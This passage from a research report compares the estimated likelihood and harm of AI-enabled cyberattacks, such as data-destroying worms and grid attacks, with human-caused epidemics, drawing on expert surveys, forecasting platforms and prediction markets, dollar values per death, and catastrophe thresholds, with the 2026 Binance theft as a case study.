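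Anthropic tried something similar in 2026, when it initially limited its Mythos model to about 150 vetted organizations. Unlike the policy in the survey, Anthropic's set no date for open release.

The longer-term balance between attackers and defenders is harder to predict. Software companies could use AI to remove flaws before they release a product, and the authors think this might start to favor defenders within six to twelve months, as new software replaces old. Their risk model omits any benefit to defenders, so it may overstate the added damage over a full year. They expect most of the danger in the first weeks and months, when attackers can use new exploits against unpatched computers.

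### An attack on the power grid

Halstead and Righetti chose worms partly because one narrow capability could make such an attack much easier. Matthew van der Merwe, in a study for GovAI, found no single capability AI could provide that would do the same for attacks on the power grid. He examined what it would take to cause $100 billion in damage, either by physically damaging important equipment or by starting a spreading blackout and keeping the power off. In both cases, the attacker would need many different skills and have to coordinate attacks on dozens or hundreds of targets.

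His conclusions about likelihood are qualitative and differ by type of attacker. Less skilled groups would need AI to handle almost the whole operation. An AI system that could do that would probably create more serious dangers elsewhere, so developers would have reason to restrict it well before considering the risk to the grid.

The most powerful states may already be able to carry out such an attack. Van der Merwe thinks fear of retaliation or escalation strongly discourages them outside active conflict, so making the attack easier would have an unclear effect on the risk. In the worm model's terms, these states have high capability but low willingness. Any estimate of the yearly chance of an attack would then depend heavily on the chance of war, which a test of an AI model's hacking skills cannot measure.

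He considers attacks causing $10 billion in damage qualitatively easier, and suggests that this amount may be a more useful threshold for deciding when developers need stronger safeguards. But if damage rises in proportion to disruption, even $10 billion in damage would require about 1,000 times as much disruption as any cyberattack on a grid has caused. McDonnell (2026) reported in *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* that the United States had so far avoided a large-scale breach of its grid, although a senior energy official described the threat as "escalating and intensifying".

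### Nine models of other cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the research organization SaferAI, models nine types of attack by groups with different levels of skill. One model covers ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays, and another covers a well-resourced team disrupting infrastructure.

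Each model calculates expected annual damage in dollars by multiplying four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. To estimate the chance of success, the researchers divided each attack into steps from a public catalog of attackers' methods. They first used past cases and reports about criminal groups to estimate a baseline, which is the damage with little or no use of AI. A specialist reviewed each baseline.

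The researchers then asked how the four quantities would change as AI became better at two sets of test tasks. Cybench consists of exercises from hacking competitions, and BountyBench tests whether AI can find, exploit and repair flaws in real software. For one of the nine attack types, nine cybersecurity experts estimated what attackers could do with AI that had reached particular levels on these tests. The experts gave a range for each answer, discussed their disagreements with a facilitator, and answered again. For the other eight types, language models acting as experts supplied the estimates, and a human expert checked them for implausible values.

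Several modest increases can together nearly double the expected damage from cyberattacks. Suppose 100 groups each make ten attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $1 million in damage. Expected damage is then $50 million a year. If AI increases the number of groups, the attempts per group and the success rate by a fifth each, and the damage per success by a tenth, expected damage rises to $95 million.

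In seven of the nine models, the AI systems available during the study increased expected damage. Expected damage rose significantly more when the researchers assumed that AI could reliably complete every task in both tests. All four quantities contributed to the increase, and AI did not consistently help either the weakest or the strongest attackers more. In the worm study, by contrast, the lack of one capability held back many willing people. A developer that looked only for elite exploits could therefore miss much of AI's effect on other attacks.

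The human experts disagreed much more about the numbers of attackers and attempts and about dollar amounts than about chances of success, partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%, while the number of attackers could grow tenfold. They also disagreed more as the test tasks became harder, so their estimates were least certain for the most capable AI. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions at this stage. The direction of the results deserves more confidence than their size, although the result for most of the nine models comes from simulated experts.

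These increases can't be compared with those from the worm study, because Murray and colleagues started from a world with almost no AI, while Halstead and Righetti started from the AI of 2025. They also don't measure the chance of a disaster, since a rise in ordinary attacks alone could double expected annual damage.

Ordinary attacks already cause measurable losses. The FBI received 22,364 complaints related to AI in 2025, with losses of $893 million, according to SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), a news report on the bureau's crime figures. That is about 4% of all cybercrime losses reported to the FBI that year, or about $40,000 per complaint. The true total is probably higher, since many victims do not report the crime or do not know that AI played a part. A single worm as costly as NotPetya would cause about eleven times the losses in all these complaints combined.

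Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026) point out in *Global Cybercrime Damages* that developers' safety policies usually deal with single large attacks, whereas cybercrime causes harm through many separate incidents. They note that the EU code of practice refers to "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", a phrase that could cover many smaller attacks. On that reading, a developer might have to act on a steady rise in fraud and ransomware even if it thought a worm causing $10 billion in damage was very unlikely.

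## Open forecasting platforms and prediction markets

Crowds on two open platforms gave final forecasts of 4% or less on three questions about AI-enabled cyberattacks, and none of the events happened. Most biological questions run to 2030 or later, so few have resolved. The closest thing to a direct comparison is a Metaculus series on catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity, in which biotechnology and AI are rated almost equally likely causes.

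### How a question works

Forecasting platforms combine participants' latest probabilities on a question into one crowd forecast. Metaculus uses a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, which limits the influence of people who forecast once and never update. Once the answer is known, an administrator applies the resolution criteria and the site scores everyone who took part.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the initiative's site used the Brier score, a measure borrowed from weather forecasting. In its simplest form, the score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. A 4% forecast scores 0.04², or 0.0016, if the event doesn't happen and 0.96², or about 0.92, if it does. Small probabilities are hard to tell apart on this scale. If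 a disaster doesn't happen, a 0.1% forecast scores only about 0.0001 better than a 1% forecast.

Metaculus uses a logarithmic score instead. Its baseline score is 100 for complete confidence in the right answer and 0 for a forecast of 50%, and it heavily penalizes confident mistakes. If the disaster happens, a forecaster who said 0.1% loses 332 points more than one who said 1%.

On a prediction market, a contract that sells for 21 cents and pays one dollar if an event happens implies about a 21% chance of that event. Polymarket and Kalshi use real money, while Manifold uses a play currency called mana. Traders who think a price is wrong can profit by correcting it, and can stake more if they are more confident. Metaculus forecasters don't stake money or play currency on their predictions.

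### Settled questions

Every event in this table failed to happen by its deadline.

| Event | Deadline | Final crowd forecast | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure disaster costing over $1 billion, widely attributed to an AI cyberattack | End of 2024 | 0.5% | 84 |
| Major cyberattack that uses a language model in an important way | End of 2024 | 0.4% | 132 |
| State's AI-enabled attack disrupts critical infrastructure in a G20 country | End of June 2026 | 4% | 67 |
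| Bioterror attack on crops or livestock | 2020 | 5% | 155 |

Two Metaculus users, dschwarz and will_aldred (2023), wrote the first question, *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country be widely...*. Its wording made a yes unlikely even if attackers were using AI. Very few cyberattacks of any kind cost $1 billion, and Halstead and Righetti count only two worms since 2009 that did. The damage also had to come from an infrastructure disaster that was widely blamed on AI. Investigators often can't tell whether an attacker used AI, so the question could have resolved as no even after a real AI-enabled disaster. The same two users also asked about a theft of more than $10 million in intellectual property attributed to an AI cyberattack. That threshold is a hundredth as large, but the median forecast from 63 forecasters was still only 5%.

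The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption...* (2025) set a far lower threshold for damage. A two-hour outage or a $1 million loss could count as significant disruption, and an AI-written phishing email to an employee could count as substantial use of AI. A credible report calling the attack "AI-assisted" was enough evidence.

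Other conditions made that question much less likely to resolve "yes". A government agency, large security company or similar body had to link the attack to a state, so a criminal gang's use of AI to close a hospital would not count. Spying that disrupted nothing would not count either, nor would an attack that affected only countries outside the question's list of 19, such as Poland or Spain. The question was also open for little more than six months. Its "no" resolution therefore doesn't rule out many damaging attacks by criminals using AI.

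The final 4% is also a poor summary of what that crowd believed. A participant's record in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* shows the consensus at 20% on January 12, 2026, and 15% about a month later. Much of the decline could be explained by the shorter time remaining. If forecasters' estimate of the daily risk stayed constant, a forecast of 20% in mid-January would fall to about 17% a month later and to 4% a month before the deadline.

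Final values can hide even larger differences. The 2023 Metaculus question *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs in some...* (LLMs are large language models) ended at 0.4%. According to a copy of the criteria on Manifold, an attack would have counted if it caused one death, $10 million in damage or a stoppage at a single hospital. The crowd's baseline score, averaged over the life of the question, was only 16.2, which implies a typical forecast of roughly 44%. In a version with a September 2024 deadline, 32 forecasters, some possibly bots, put the chance at 35%. The crowd had apparently considered such an attack quite likely and lowered its forecast as the deadline approached.

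Metaculus lists a baseline score of 95.1 for the question on the $1 billion disaster. By the same calculation, forecasts on it averaged about 3%, and the crowd was confident throughout. On both questions, the combined forecast scored better than the average participant, which supports the usual case for pooling estimates.

These results can't show that the low forecasts were accurate. If the true chance of the $1 billion disaster had been 10% instead of 1%, the question would still have had a 90% chance of resolving no. A platform would need many similar questions to tell a 1% chance from a 10% chance.

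The biological record is even more limited. Metaculus' *Pandemic series* includes the settled question on crops and livestock, and another in which 131 forecasters gave a median of 15% for a devastating bioterror attack by 2025. No such attack is publicly known. The forecast looks high compared with the expert estimates of less than 1% a year for human-caused epidemics, but one outcome can't show whether it was too high.

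### Questions about later years

The next table gives the most recent available forecast for each question. The Manifold figures in the last column are approximate numbers of traders.

| Event | Platform | Forecast | Date of forecast | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on AI systems causes a significant US blackout before 2028 | Metaculus | 11% | October 2025 | 45 |
| AI malfunction kills 100 people or costs $1 billion before 2032 | Metaculus | 80% | October 2025 | 141 |
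| AI malfunction kills 1,000 people or costs $200 billion before 2032 | Metaculus | 40% | October 2025 | 41 |
| AI's actions directly cost $1 billion or 100 lives by the end of 2030 | Manifold | 71% | October 2025 | 71 |
| Synthetic biological weapons infect 100 people by 2030 | Metaculus | 25% | Late 2025 | 160 |
| Engineered organism causes a major outbreak before 2030 | RAND Forecasting Initiative | 7% | December 2025 | Not listed |
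| AI-designed pathogen leads the World Health Organization to declare an emergency by July 2030 | Manifold | 21% | May 2026 | 27 |
| Engineered pandemic infects a billion people within five years of artificial general intelligence | Metaculus | 5% | June 2026 | 57 |

None of the first four questions measures the risk of an AI-enabled cyber catastrophe. The blackout question is about attacks that target AI systems. It could resolve yes if an ordinary hacker disabled an AI system running part of the grid, but might not if an AI-enabled attack hit conventional grid controls. The other three are mainly about harm caused by AI.

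The 40% figure, which came from a small crowd, is also much higher than a recruited panel's forecast. An AI malfunction that killed 1,000 people or cost $200 billion would easily meet the Forecasting Research Institute's threshold of 50 deaths or $100 billion. But the institute's experts implied only about a 16% chance of an event meeting that lower threshold by 2031, even though their question included attacks, so the two forecasts can't both be right. With only 41 participants, the Metaculus question lends little support to the case Saeri and colleagues made from it.

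The 25% for synthetic weapons and the 7% for an engineered outbreak cover similar periods but very different events. The synthetic weapons question requires one hundred infections, which would be a small outbreak. The engineered outbreak question, which RAND introduced in *Will human bioengineering activities cause a biological event of high consequence...* (2025), requires a pandemic or a widespread animal or plant disease. It counts laboratory accidents as well as attacks, but not the release of a pathogen that already exists in nature. It also requires either a credible admission by the responsible party or at least two recognized sources attributing the outbreak to engineering, but it does not require that AI was involved.

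Fifteen Metaculus forecasters estimated the date, rather than the probability, of a biological attack on crops or livestock that causes 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Their median was September 2045, and the middle half of their estimates ran from December 2031 to April 2067.

Manifold's question about an AI-designed pathogen is the most direct of the biological questions, but its 21% probability is weak evidence because it comes from about 27 traders. One trader estimated a 20% chance that AI designs a pathogen unaided and a 90% chance that it does so with substantial human input. He then gave a 10% chance of escape from the laboratory and a 50% chance of enough spread to cause an emergency. Multiplying these gives 1% for the unaided case and 4.5% for the assisted one. He considered escape but not deliberate release, which could account for some of the gap between his figures and the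 market's 21%.

### AI and biotechnology in the Ragnarök series

Metaculus began its Ragnarök series in 2018. The opening question, *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10% during...* (Tamay, 2018), defines a catastrophe as the loss of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. In October 2025, the 413 forecasters put the chance of one by 2100 at 35%. Other questions cover what would cause such a catastrophe if one happened, and whether a catastrophe with a particular cause would kill at least 95% of humanity.

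| | Biotechnology | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it is the cause, if a catastrophe happens | 22.8% | 25% |
| Implied chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 | 8% | 9% |
| Chance that at least 95% of people die, if it happens | 7% | 30% |
| Implied chance of losing at least 95% by 2100 | 0.6% | 2.6% |

The first row comes from 225 forecasters on biotechnology in November 2025 and 468 on AI in June 2026. The implied chances come from multiplying the crowd's answers to separate questions. They are approximate because the answers come from different people on different dates, and because more than one catastrophe could happen before 2100.

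By these figures, AI and biological catastrophes are about equally likely to kill a tenth of humanity, but an AI catastrophe is more than four times as likely to kill nearly everyone. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament estimated a larger gap between the two risks at the one-tenth threshold, and their biological estimate of 0.8% was a tenth of the Metaculus crowd's.

Forecasters also disagreed much more about AI than about biotechnology. In October 2024, the median forecast for AI as the cause was 30%, and the middle half of forecasts ran from 10% to 66.6%. For biotechnology, the median was 23%, and the middle half ran from 15% to 35%. A two-point difference between medians means little when forecasters on one question disagree this much.

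The series does not separate out AI-enabled attacks. Its AI question concerns an "artificial intelligence failure-mode", so an AI-designed virus would more naturally count as biotechnology, as in the 2022 tournament. A Manifold series on AI deaths has the same problem. When asked whether a pandemic from an AI-designed bioweapon would count, its creator, Scrooge McDuck, admitted in *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform* to having no worked-out classification.

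On timing, 38 Metaculus forecasters gave a median date of March 2052 for a biological catastrophe, assuming that one happens this century.

### How much weight the crowds deserve

Platforms update quickly and keep public records that let outsiders check old forecasts. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, which collected 200,901 forecasts from 3,433 people, has closed, but its archive still shows 298 scored questions and how the crowd's forecast on each one changed. A platform can also close before its long-range questions settle. RAND's ended more than three years before its question on engineered outbreaks was due to settle.

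Specialized questions can attract very few forecasters. Metaculus displayed a 19% chance of a large-scale cyberattack involving generative AI in 2025, based on three forecasters. A question about when OpenAI would report particular levels of cybersecurity risk had only one forecaster. The stakes can also be small. On Manifold's copy of the $1 billion disaster question, the most successful trader made a profit of 56 mana, while the site offers new users 1,000 mana to start trading.

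Even when real money is at stake, traders may have little incentive to correct the price of a distant event. Suppose a contract on a bioterror attack within four years sells for 4 cents. A trader who is sure that no attack will happen can pay 96 cents for the opposite contract and receive a dollar at the end, a return of about 1% a year. She could earn more in a savings account, so the price may stay at 4 cents even if most traders think the risk is below 4%. Interest on deposits would reduce this distortion. Traders also have little reason to bet that an event will happen if it might kill them or destroy the market, because they may be unable to collect.

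One alternative is to score people on something that will be known sooner. In a 2021 experiment preserved in the RAND archive, forecasters gave unscored beliefs about whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory in Wuhan. In a companion question, 99 people predicted what the crowd's consensus would be on October 1, and those predictions could be scored. This method has the same weakness as the tournament's reciprocal scoring.

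Paired questions about cyber and biology are rare. Epoch AI, a research organization, analyzed one pair in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, using an open survey of 421 people. The median forecasts were a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its cybersecurity risk rating from low to medium in 2025, and a 30% chance that it would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high. Both increases happened. However, the two questions used different thresholds, and the ratings describe capabilities, not attacks. The respondents came mainly through a newsletter and social media, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that highly advanced AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome.

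Chris Adams, interviewed in RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices*, prefers forecasts of measurable quantities to yes-or-no questions about rare events. The RAND Forecasting Initiative applied this approach to biology. To estimate how many people outside government could cause a pandemic, it asked how many trained researchers were entering virology and what resources biotechnology startups had. Such questions can be resolved with ordinary statistics, without waiting for a disaster, and they are directly relevant to the first quantities in Righetti's model. They do not measure how many of those people would want to attack.

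## How severity thresholds and definitions change which risk comes first

Forecasters' estimates suggest that data-damaging worms costing at least $10 billion are much more likely than human-caused epidemics costing that much. At around $1 trillion, epidemics look somewhat more likely. The ranking also depends on how the added risk from AI is measured. New AI capabilities would raise the chance of a worm by more percentage points, but they would raise the chance of an epidemic by a larger multiple and, on most estimates, add more expected harm from epidemics than from worms.

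### Likelihood at two sizes of disaster

Halstead and Righetti collected forecasts of worm damage in 2026 at several levels of severity. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 forecasters about a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that causes at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The table gives the median one-year probabilities from both studies, not conditional on any new AI capability.

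| Size of disaster | Worms, experts | Worms, superforecasters | Human-caused outbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least $10 billion | about 12% | about 5% | not asked |
| Around $1 trillion | 0.095% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

The 12% and 5% are inferred from the worm survey's published increases. The trillion-dollar worm figures cover total damage of $1 trillion to $10 trillion from all worms in the year.

Between the two rows, the experts' estimate for worms falls by a factor of more than 100 and the superforecasters' by a factor of 50. A worm slows as it runs out of vulnerable computers, while an epidemic is more likely to keep growing once established. In Righetti's model of lone attackers, epidemics that kill more than 10,000 people kill 2.5 million on average.

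If the worm estimates fall steadily between the two sizes, the chance of a $100 billion worm is about 1.1% for the experts and 0.7% for the superforecasters. The chance of a worm falls to 0.3%, the estimate for a $1 trillion outbreak, at roughly $300 billion in damage. The two risks probably change order somewhat below that amount, because a $300 billion outbreak must be more likely than a $1 trillion one.

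The top row has no matching estimate for outbreaks. The closest recent figure is Righetti's 0.15% a year for an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths, but it excludes accidents and larger groups of attackers. Estimates from the 2022 forecasting tournament were much higher. Superforecasters expected two bioweapon attacks with more than 1,000 deaths by 2050, and biological risk experts expected 3.4, which is about 7% and 12% a year if spread evenly over 28 years. Those rates are close to the estimates for a $10 billion worm, but they are hard to believe, since terrorist attacks with biological agents killed only nine people between 1970 and 2019, while NotPetya may have cost $10 billion. Worms therefore probably come first at this level of severity, though not every panel would agree.

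The evidence that epidemics come first at the $1 trillion threshold is weaker, because the gap between 0.1% and 0.3% is small compared with the disagreement among the outbreak forecasters, a quarter of whom gave 0.005% or less.

### Differences between the two surveys

The forecasts came from different people and concern different years. Respondents asked about worms also had to assume that AI would not improve further, while those forecasting outbreaks could allow for progress up to 2028. That difference alone could make outbreaks look more likely than worms.

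The cyber question is also narrower than the outbreak question. It covers only worms that damage data. Halstead and Righetti exclude espionage, attacks on physical equipment, and worms that do harm only by flooding networks with traffic or by building networks of hijacked computers. The outbreak question covers any pathogen that people release, by accident or on purpose. If accidents made up half of the 0.3%, deliberate outbreaks would have a 0.15% chance, barely above the figure for worms. If the comparison covered all deliberate attacks of both kinds, cyber risk might therefore equal or exceed biological risk even at the $1 trillion threshold.

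But anyone who accepts Halstead and Righetti's rough upper limit of $150 billion in damage from a worm today would rank biology ahead by much more than a factor of three.

### How many dollars is a death worth?

Comparing expected harm requires a single unit. Righetti values each death at $8.75 million. He started from US government guidance, under which most agencies use $5 million to $9 million, and adjusted for inflation. At that rate, the 12,000 deaths a year that AI adds in his main scenario amount to about $105 billion in harm, and the 6,000 implied by his reviewers' medians amount to about $53 billion.

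In direct forecasts, experts put the added damage from worms at $52 billion a year, and superforecasters put it at $23 billion. Halstead and Righetti's risk model gives only $1 billion to $10 billion.

Righetti describes his value per death as a normative choice and lists several alternatives. The table applies them to both estimates of added deaths.

| Basis for the value | Value per death | Added harm, Righetti | Added harm, reviewers |
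|---|---|---|---|
| US government guidance | $8.75 million | $105 billion | $53 billion |
| Statistical summary of published studies | $7 million | $84 billion | $42 billion |
| $100,000 for each of 30 lost years of life | $3 million | $36 billion | $18 billion |
| Four times average world consumption for each lost year | $1.5 million | $18 billion | $9 billion |
| A value scaled to income | $1.3 million | $16 billion | $8 billion |

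With the American value, epidemics add at least as much harm as worms by every estimate. At $3 million per death, even Righetti's higher figure for epidemics falls below the experts' $52 billion for worms, and his reviewers' figure falls below the superforecasters' $23 billion, though epidemics still exceed the whole range of the worm model. Halstead and Righetti trust their model more than the direct forecasts, so a reader who agrees would put epidemics first at most of these values.

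Critics object that the American figure for the value of a life reflects what a rich country can pay, while an epidemic would kill people all over the world. Scaling the value to income solves that problem but treats a rich person's life as worth more than a poor person's. Economic losses raise a similar issue because, as Righetti observes, losing $100 hurts a farmer in rural Kenya far more than a banker in New York. Giving more weight to poor people's losses would probably make epidemics look worse relative to computer worms, because pandemics tend to hit poor countries harder, while much of the cost of a worm falls on large companies. Righetti estimated that this weighting would raise the economic cost of a pandemic by about a quarter, but he left it out of his results.

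Each side of the comparison also leaves out some harm. Righetti's headline figures count only deaths, though he estimates that economic damage would add just $0.57 million per death. Halstead and Righetti count only economic damage, so their figures would exclude patients who died because a worm shut down hospitals. At the American rate, 1,000 such deaths would be valued at $8.75 billion, nearly as much as NotPetya cost.

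The type of average matters more. Righetti's 12,000 deaths a year is the difference between two medians, while the direct worm forecasts are means, which give full weight to rare, enormous losses. His intervals suggest that the means for epidemics are about four times as high as the medians, which would bring the added harm to around $400 billion. But among the six subject experts who reviewed his work, the medians rose by only 2,000 deaths a year with AI. That is worth $17.5 billion, less than either direct forecast for worms.

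### The order under each measure

In the next table, the worm column lists the experts' figure, then the superforecasters', and its probabilities are for worms costing at least $10 billion. The epidemic column lists Righetti's figure, then his reviewers', for epidemics that a lone attacker starts and that kill more than 10,000 people. Deaths are converted to dollars at $8.75 million each.

| Measure | Worms | Epidemics | Which comes first |
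|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly likelihood before the AI capability | 12%, 5% | 0.15%, 0.1% | Worms |
| Yearly expected harm before the AI capability | $15 billion, $10 billion | $18 billion, $18 billion | Epidemics, narrowly |
| Relative rise in likelihood | 3.5 times, 3 times | 7 times, 6 times | Epidemics |
| Added percentage points | 29, 10 | 0.9, 0.5 | Worms |
| Added expected harm, direct worm forecast | $52 billion, $23 billion | $105 billion, $53 billion | Epidemics, or a tie |
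| Added expected harm, worm model | $1 billion to $10 billion | $105 billion, $53 billion | Epidemics |

The narrow gap in expected harm before the AI capability depends on worm forecasts that Halstead and Righetti consider implausibly high. They also multiplied the chance of a $10 billion worm by a range of likely damage, which gave $2.4 billion a year for the experts and about $1 billion for the superforecasters. Epidemics lead worms by a wide margin on those figures. If the AI capability raises the worm figures to 3.5 and 3 times their original level, as reported, it adds about $6 billion and $2 billion in harm a year, which is consistent with the risk model.

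The relative rise in likelihood is the least reliable basis for a ranking. A 12% chance can rise only about eightfold before reaching 100%, while a 0.15% chance can rise more than 600-fold. One study also assumed that AI would help with writing exploits, while the other assumed it would help with laboratory work and attack planning. There is no reason to think these advances are equally large or equally likely to happen soon. Either study would have produced a larger increase if it had assumed a greater advance.

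### Thresholds that accept deaths or dollars

Under many definitions, an event is a catastrophe if it causes either a certain number of deaths or a certain dollar amount of damage. Dividing the dollar threshold by the death threshold gives the amount of damage equivalent to one death under that definition.

| Definition | Deaths | Damage | Dollars per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi study, catastrophic level | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |
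| Outbreak survey | 100,000 | $1 trillion | $10 million |
| California's SB 53 | 50, including serious injuries | $1 billion | $20 million |
| OpenAI's "severe harm" | thousands, including grave injuries | hundreds of billions | about $100 million |
| Metaculus question on AI malfunctions | 1,000 | $200 billion | $200 million |
| Forecasting panel, 2026 | 50 | $100 billion | $2 billion |

The outbreak survey's rate is close to Righetti's $8.75 million per death, so its two criteria describe disasters of similar size. The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues sets a much lower threshold for economic damage than for deaths, which favors cyber. At Righetti's value, its $100 billion threshold is equivalent to about 11,400 deaths, but a disaster that qualifies through deaths alone must kill a million people.

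An epidemic could also meet the Delphi study's financial criterion. At $0.57 million in economic damage per death, it would reach $100 billion after killing about 175,000 people. If each death is counted as a further $8.75 million in harm, the total by then would be about $1.6 trillion. A computer worm whose harm was purely financial would meet the criterion at $100 billion, one-sixteenth as much. Experts who considered both dangers equally harmful on average could therefore have given cyber a much higher chance of reaching the catastrophic level.

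Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some experts may have focused on financial harm because it is easy to quantify. They also warn that small changes to the scale could move individual risks above or below the 10% chance of catastrophe they use for comparison.

A definition with a low threshold for deaths but a high one for economic damage has the opposite effect. OpenAI's definition covers an outbreak that kills several thousand people, a loss of perhaps $30 billion at Righetti's rate, but not a worm that does $90 billion in purely economic damage. Righetti concludes that his main AI scenario meets this definition. The added damage from worms would not meet it, even at the experts' direct forecast of $52 billion a year. Both risks would qualify under California's law, which sets a threshold of $1 billion.

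The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel used the highest rate in the table, and its threshold of 50 deaths probably mattered much more in practice than its threshold of $100 billion in losses. That rules out most worms unless they disrupt hospitals or other essential services. Forecasters still named cyberattacks among the most likely causes, so they either expected such attacks to kill people or thought losses of $100 billion were plausible.

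### AI-enabled, AI-caused or any cause

Most baseline forecasts count events from any cause. The 12% for worms and the 0.3% for outbreaks include attacks in which AI plays no part. A question about AI-enabled harm also needs a rule for how much AI must contribute.

One option is to count any attack in which someone used AI. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, applies a rule of this kind in an entry in its incident monitor, *AI-Driven Attacks Fuel Major Crypto Thefts in 2026* (2026). The entry covers cryptocurrency thefts of more than $600 million, which the monitor labels an AI incident partly because the thieves used AI in social engineering (tricking people into giving access). The entry does not establish that the thefts would have failed without AI.

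Under such a loose rule, the number of AI-enabled cyberattacks will grow as hackers adopt AI for routine work, even if total damage stays the same. Biological attacks are too rare for routine use of AI to add many to the count.

A stricter rule counts only the harm that would not have happened without AI. In the worm study's AI scenario, the experts gave a 41% chance of a $10 billion worm, but 12 percentage points of that risk existed already, so AI adds about 29. In Righetti's scenario, AI adds 0.9 of the 1.05 percentage points of epidemic risk. Worms come first under either rule in these two scenarios, at about 39 times as likely as epidemics if every event counts and about 32 times as likely if only the added risk does.

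When real events are judged, forecasting questions that require firm evidence of AI's role may miss more biological attacks than cyberattacks. Investigators of a suspicious outbreak might have to establish first that people caused it and then that AI helped them. A computer worm is obviously the work of people, so they would only have to establish AI's role.

AI-caused harm is another category, and it needs no attacker. If hackers sabotage a hospital's AI system and patients die, the event is a cyberattack, but it is AI-enabled only if AI materially helped the hackers. A survey that combines AI-caused and AI-enabled harm will tend to rank computer-related dangers higher, because AI systems already run on the networks that hackers attack.

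### The Binance theft

A theft in October 2026 shows how much these rules matter. Hackers took $6.34 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on October 29, according to Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews, AI Tool* (2026). Binance said the hackers had spent months getting into its systems and had used fake job interviews, a developer tool they had tampered with, and one of its own AI tools (Cabral, *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*, 2026; Constantin, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, 2026).

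Observers disagreed about what this meant. *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft* (Sinkewicz, 2026) quoted Eric Schiffer, who saw the theft as a sign of a coming "bloodbath of AI hacking". It appeared on October 30, four days before the press reported Binance's explanation. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, a cybersecurity expert said the company's own AI tools had become part of the hack, exposing the risk from failures in workplace AI security. The headline of Landymore (2026), *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened*..., attributed the hack to employees' "vibe coding", or having AI write software from plain-language instructions.

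Under the loose rule, the theft was AI-enabled because an AI tool was part of a deliberate crime. Under the strict rule, it was AI-enabled only if the hackers needed that tool to reach the money. If Landymore's headline is right, AI also made the company easier to attack, a kind of help that most forecasts of AI-enabled hacking don't cover. Even so, the theft would not be mainly AI-caused, because people planned and carried it out.

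The size of the damage is also debatable. The full $6.34 billion exceeds California's $1 billion threshold but not the $10 billion in the worm survey. Binance's co-chief executive, Richard Teng, said the company had replenished 98% of the affected assets. Counting only the remaining 2% would give about $127 million, below California's threshold, but that would understate Binance's own loss if the company paid for the replacement. The theft of $6.34 billion in cryptocurrency probably did less harm to society than the same amount of worm damage would, because theft moves wealth between owners, whereas NotPetya stopped businesses from producing anything.

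The theft also does not count toward the worm forecasts, because the hackers stole assets and did not release a worm that destroyed data. Several thefts of this size in one year could be disastrous for the industry, and the worm survey's question could still resolve as "no".

### What merging categories does

A broad category has an advantage over narrow ones in any ranking by likelihood, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never lower than the chance of the most likely one. Suppose an expert gives cyberattacks a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, biological weapons 3% and all other weapons 8%. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (0.88 × 0.97 × 0.92), or about 21%.

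The Delphi panel's average for its merged category of weapons and cyberattacks was also 21%, which ranked second by likelihood of catastrophe, although the split here is invented. With this split, none of the three parts would have ranked above power centralization (18%) or competitive dynamics (16.6%), and biological weapons, at 3%, would have ranked below all 24 of the study's risks. An official who saw only the merged figure might spend heavily on biological defense because of it, even though it mostly reflected concern about hacking.

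Splitting a category can also lower a danger's rank. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel listed cyberattacks separately from deliberate human weaponization of AI, although an AI-enabled cyberattack is arguably an example of both. A combined category of deliberate harm might have ranked ahead of infrastructure errors.

### What longer horizons do

Over a longer period, the relative gap between the chances of a common disaster and a rare one looks smaller. The next table assumes that the yearly chances stay constant and that each year is independent of the others.

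| Period | Worm costing $10 billion, at 12% a year | Human-caused outbreak, at 0.3% a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 12% | 0.3% | 40 |
| 10 years | 72% | 3% | 24 |
| 25 years | 96% | 7% | 13 |

Over longer periods, the worm's probability levels off near 100%, while the outbreak's keeps growing almost in proportion to time. The worm's probability also stops reflecting how often worms happen. At 12% a year, the expected number in 25 years is about three, but a question about "at least one" has the same answer whether there are three worms or one.

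A longer forecast period can change which risk ranks first if one danger grows faster than the other, but not if both yearly chances stay constant. Suppose a cyber disaster has a steady 0.1% chance each year from 2027, while a biological disaster of the same size has a 0.02% chance each year until the end of 2035 and 0.5% after that. By the end of 2035, the cyber disaster is five times as likely to have happened, at 0.9% against 0.18%. By the end of 2050, the biological disaster is about three times as likely, at 7.4% against 2.4%. Two forecasters who agreed on all these yearly figures would still give opposite rankings if one answered for 2035 and the other for 2050.

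## How respondents, wording and aggregation change the numbers

Two surveys that define an event in the same way can still report very different probabilities for it if they differ in respondents, wording or the rule for combining answers. Wording had the largest effect. Members of the public put the risk of human extinction at 5% in one format and about one in 15 million in another. The choice of respondents and combination rule usually matters less, but even a threefold difference can reverse some comparisons between cyber and biological risk.

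### Experts and superforecasters

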